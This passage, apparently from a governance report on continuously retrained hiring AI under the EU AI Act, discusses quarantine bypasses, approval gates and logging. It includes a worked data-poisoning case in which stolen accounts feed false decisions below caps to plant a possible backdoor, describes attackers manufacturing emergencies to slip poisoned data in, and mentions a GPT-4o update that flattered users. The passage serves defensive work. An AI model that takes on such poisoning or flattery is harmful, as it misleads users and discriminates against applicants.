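Sometimes a developer cannot wait out the 14-day quarantine before retraining. For example, if a popular CV-writing service changes its format in June and the tool starts ranking the service's users last, the company will want to retrain on the new format at once.

It should first ask whether going back to an older version or putting a simple rule in front of the model would solve the problem, since neither requires unchecked data. If not, the bypass record should state:

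- which gate the company skipped, and for which batch
- what harm waiting would have done
- who authorised it, and who was told
- when the normal settings come back into force
- which checks the company will do late, and by what date

The last entry in the change record matters most. If the company trains on three-day-old data on 12 June, it can keep a copy of the batch in quarantine until 23 June and then run the usual check for closed accounts. If the check finds bad data, the company retrains without it. Without this follow-up, the decisions that skipped the gate become part of the trusted data, and the company mixes later batches with them.

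Attackers can also create emergencies. If they know that the company rushes out a new model whenever rankings go wrong, they could disrupt the rankings and then submit poisoned data during the rush. Contributor caps and automatic filters take little time, so an emergency bypass should rarely skip them.

Article 43's exception for planned changes has no clause for urgency, so a company that foresees emergencies should put a shortened procedure, with its own limits, in its plan in advance. It should also count how often staff bypass the quarantine. One bypass in a year may well be justified, but ten suggest that the quarantine is too long for the product or that staff have found a way to avoid it.

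### When a contributor turns out to be hostile

On 22 May, one employer tells the company that someone has been using its recruiters' accounts since early March. The company finds eight stolen accounts. Each sent ten false decisions a week for four weeks, well below the cap of 40, and the filters caught none of them.

Because every decision carries a random code for its account, the company can add up what reached each version:

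| Version | Released | Poisoned decisions it has learned from |
|---|---|---|
| 4.30 | 23 March | 0 |
| 4.31 | 30 March | 80 |
| 4.32 | 6 April | 160 |
| 4.33 | 13 April | 240 |
| 4.34 | 20 April | 320 |
| 4.35 to 4.38 | 27 April to 18 May | 320 |

No batch contained more than 80 poisoned decisions, so no batch record would have looked alarming by itself. But each version starts from the previous one, and each of the last five has learned from 320 poisoned decisions. The company can read those 320 decisions and look for what they share. If they share a phrase, the company can add it to test applications and check whether version 4.38 ranks them higher.

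The company would roll back to version 4.30, probably for only a few days, because that version's newest data is 11 weeks old, compared with 3 weeks for version 4.38. Meanwhile it can retrain version 4.30 on all eight later batches without the 320 decisions, which are about 0.1% of the roughly 320,000 in those batches. The hashes show that the rest is the data that passed the gates. If the company had kept only weekly totals, it would have to discard all eight batches or leave the poisoned data in.

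The company also has to find the people affected. Between 30 March and 22 May, the tool may have moved cheating applicants up and honest ones down. If the logs required by Article 12 record the model version behind each ranking, the company can rank those applicants again with the repaired model and tell the employers whose shortlists would change. The Act requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, so the earliest could be deleted at the end of September. If an attack took a year to discover, the logs needed to identify the affected applicants could already be gone. The company should keep its logs for at least as long as it expects attacks to stay hidden, within the limits of data protection law.

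The provider may also have to notify the authorities. A recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute presents monitoring after release as the way to deal with risks from systems that keep learning. It also lists breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights among the serious incidents that providers must report, which could include a backdoor that made the tool discriminate against a group of applicants.

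### Too many batches to approve

The obvious objection is the approver's workload. If an approver spends 45 minutes on each batch record, weekly retraining takes 39 hours a year and daily retraining takes 274. Releasing a model every five hours, as Cursor did, would take about 1,300 hours a year, many of them at night. The approvals would also get worse, because someone who has approved 200 clean batches in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely.

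One reply is that people should approve the procedure and its limits, and let a program handle each batch. Article 43's exception rests on the same idea. The program runs the gates, writes the record, and releases the model if every result is within its limit. Otherwise it stops, and people decide what happens next.

This greatly reduces the work but does not eliminate it. If a clean batch has a 1% chance of failing each of 12 limits, and the failures are independent, about 11% of clean batches would stop. With daily retraining, that is about 41 stops a year, or fewer than one a week. The company may be tempted to widen the limits to avoid these stops, which is another reason to record changes to gates.

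Slow gates can also stay in place. The company in the example could retrain daily and still hold each day's decisions for 14 days, which would give reviewers time to read them. The hold makes the data older but does not make releases less frequent. Holding data does not help a system like Composer, whose training data has to come from the current model.

Automatic approval has two weaknesses that the plan should address. Small changes can add up, so the plan should also limit the total change since the last version a person approved, perhaps to 8%, and pause automatic approval at that point until someone has reviewed the system. The limits also protect only against problems that someone thought to measure. OpenAI had no limit on flattery when it released its GPT-4o update, so a program following the company's rules would have released it too.

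CERRE notes that providers can choose how broad to make their first assessment. A broad plan saves work later, but the provider has to show at the start that the system will stay compliant across everything the plan allows. It seems better to begin with a narrow plan and widen it as the records accumulate. People should check a few of the automatic records against the stored data each month, because a filter that has stopped working looks the same in the record as one that found nothing to reject.
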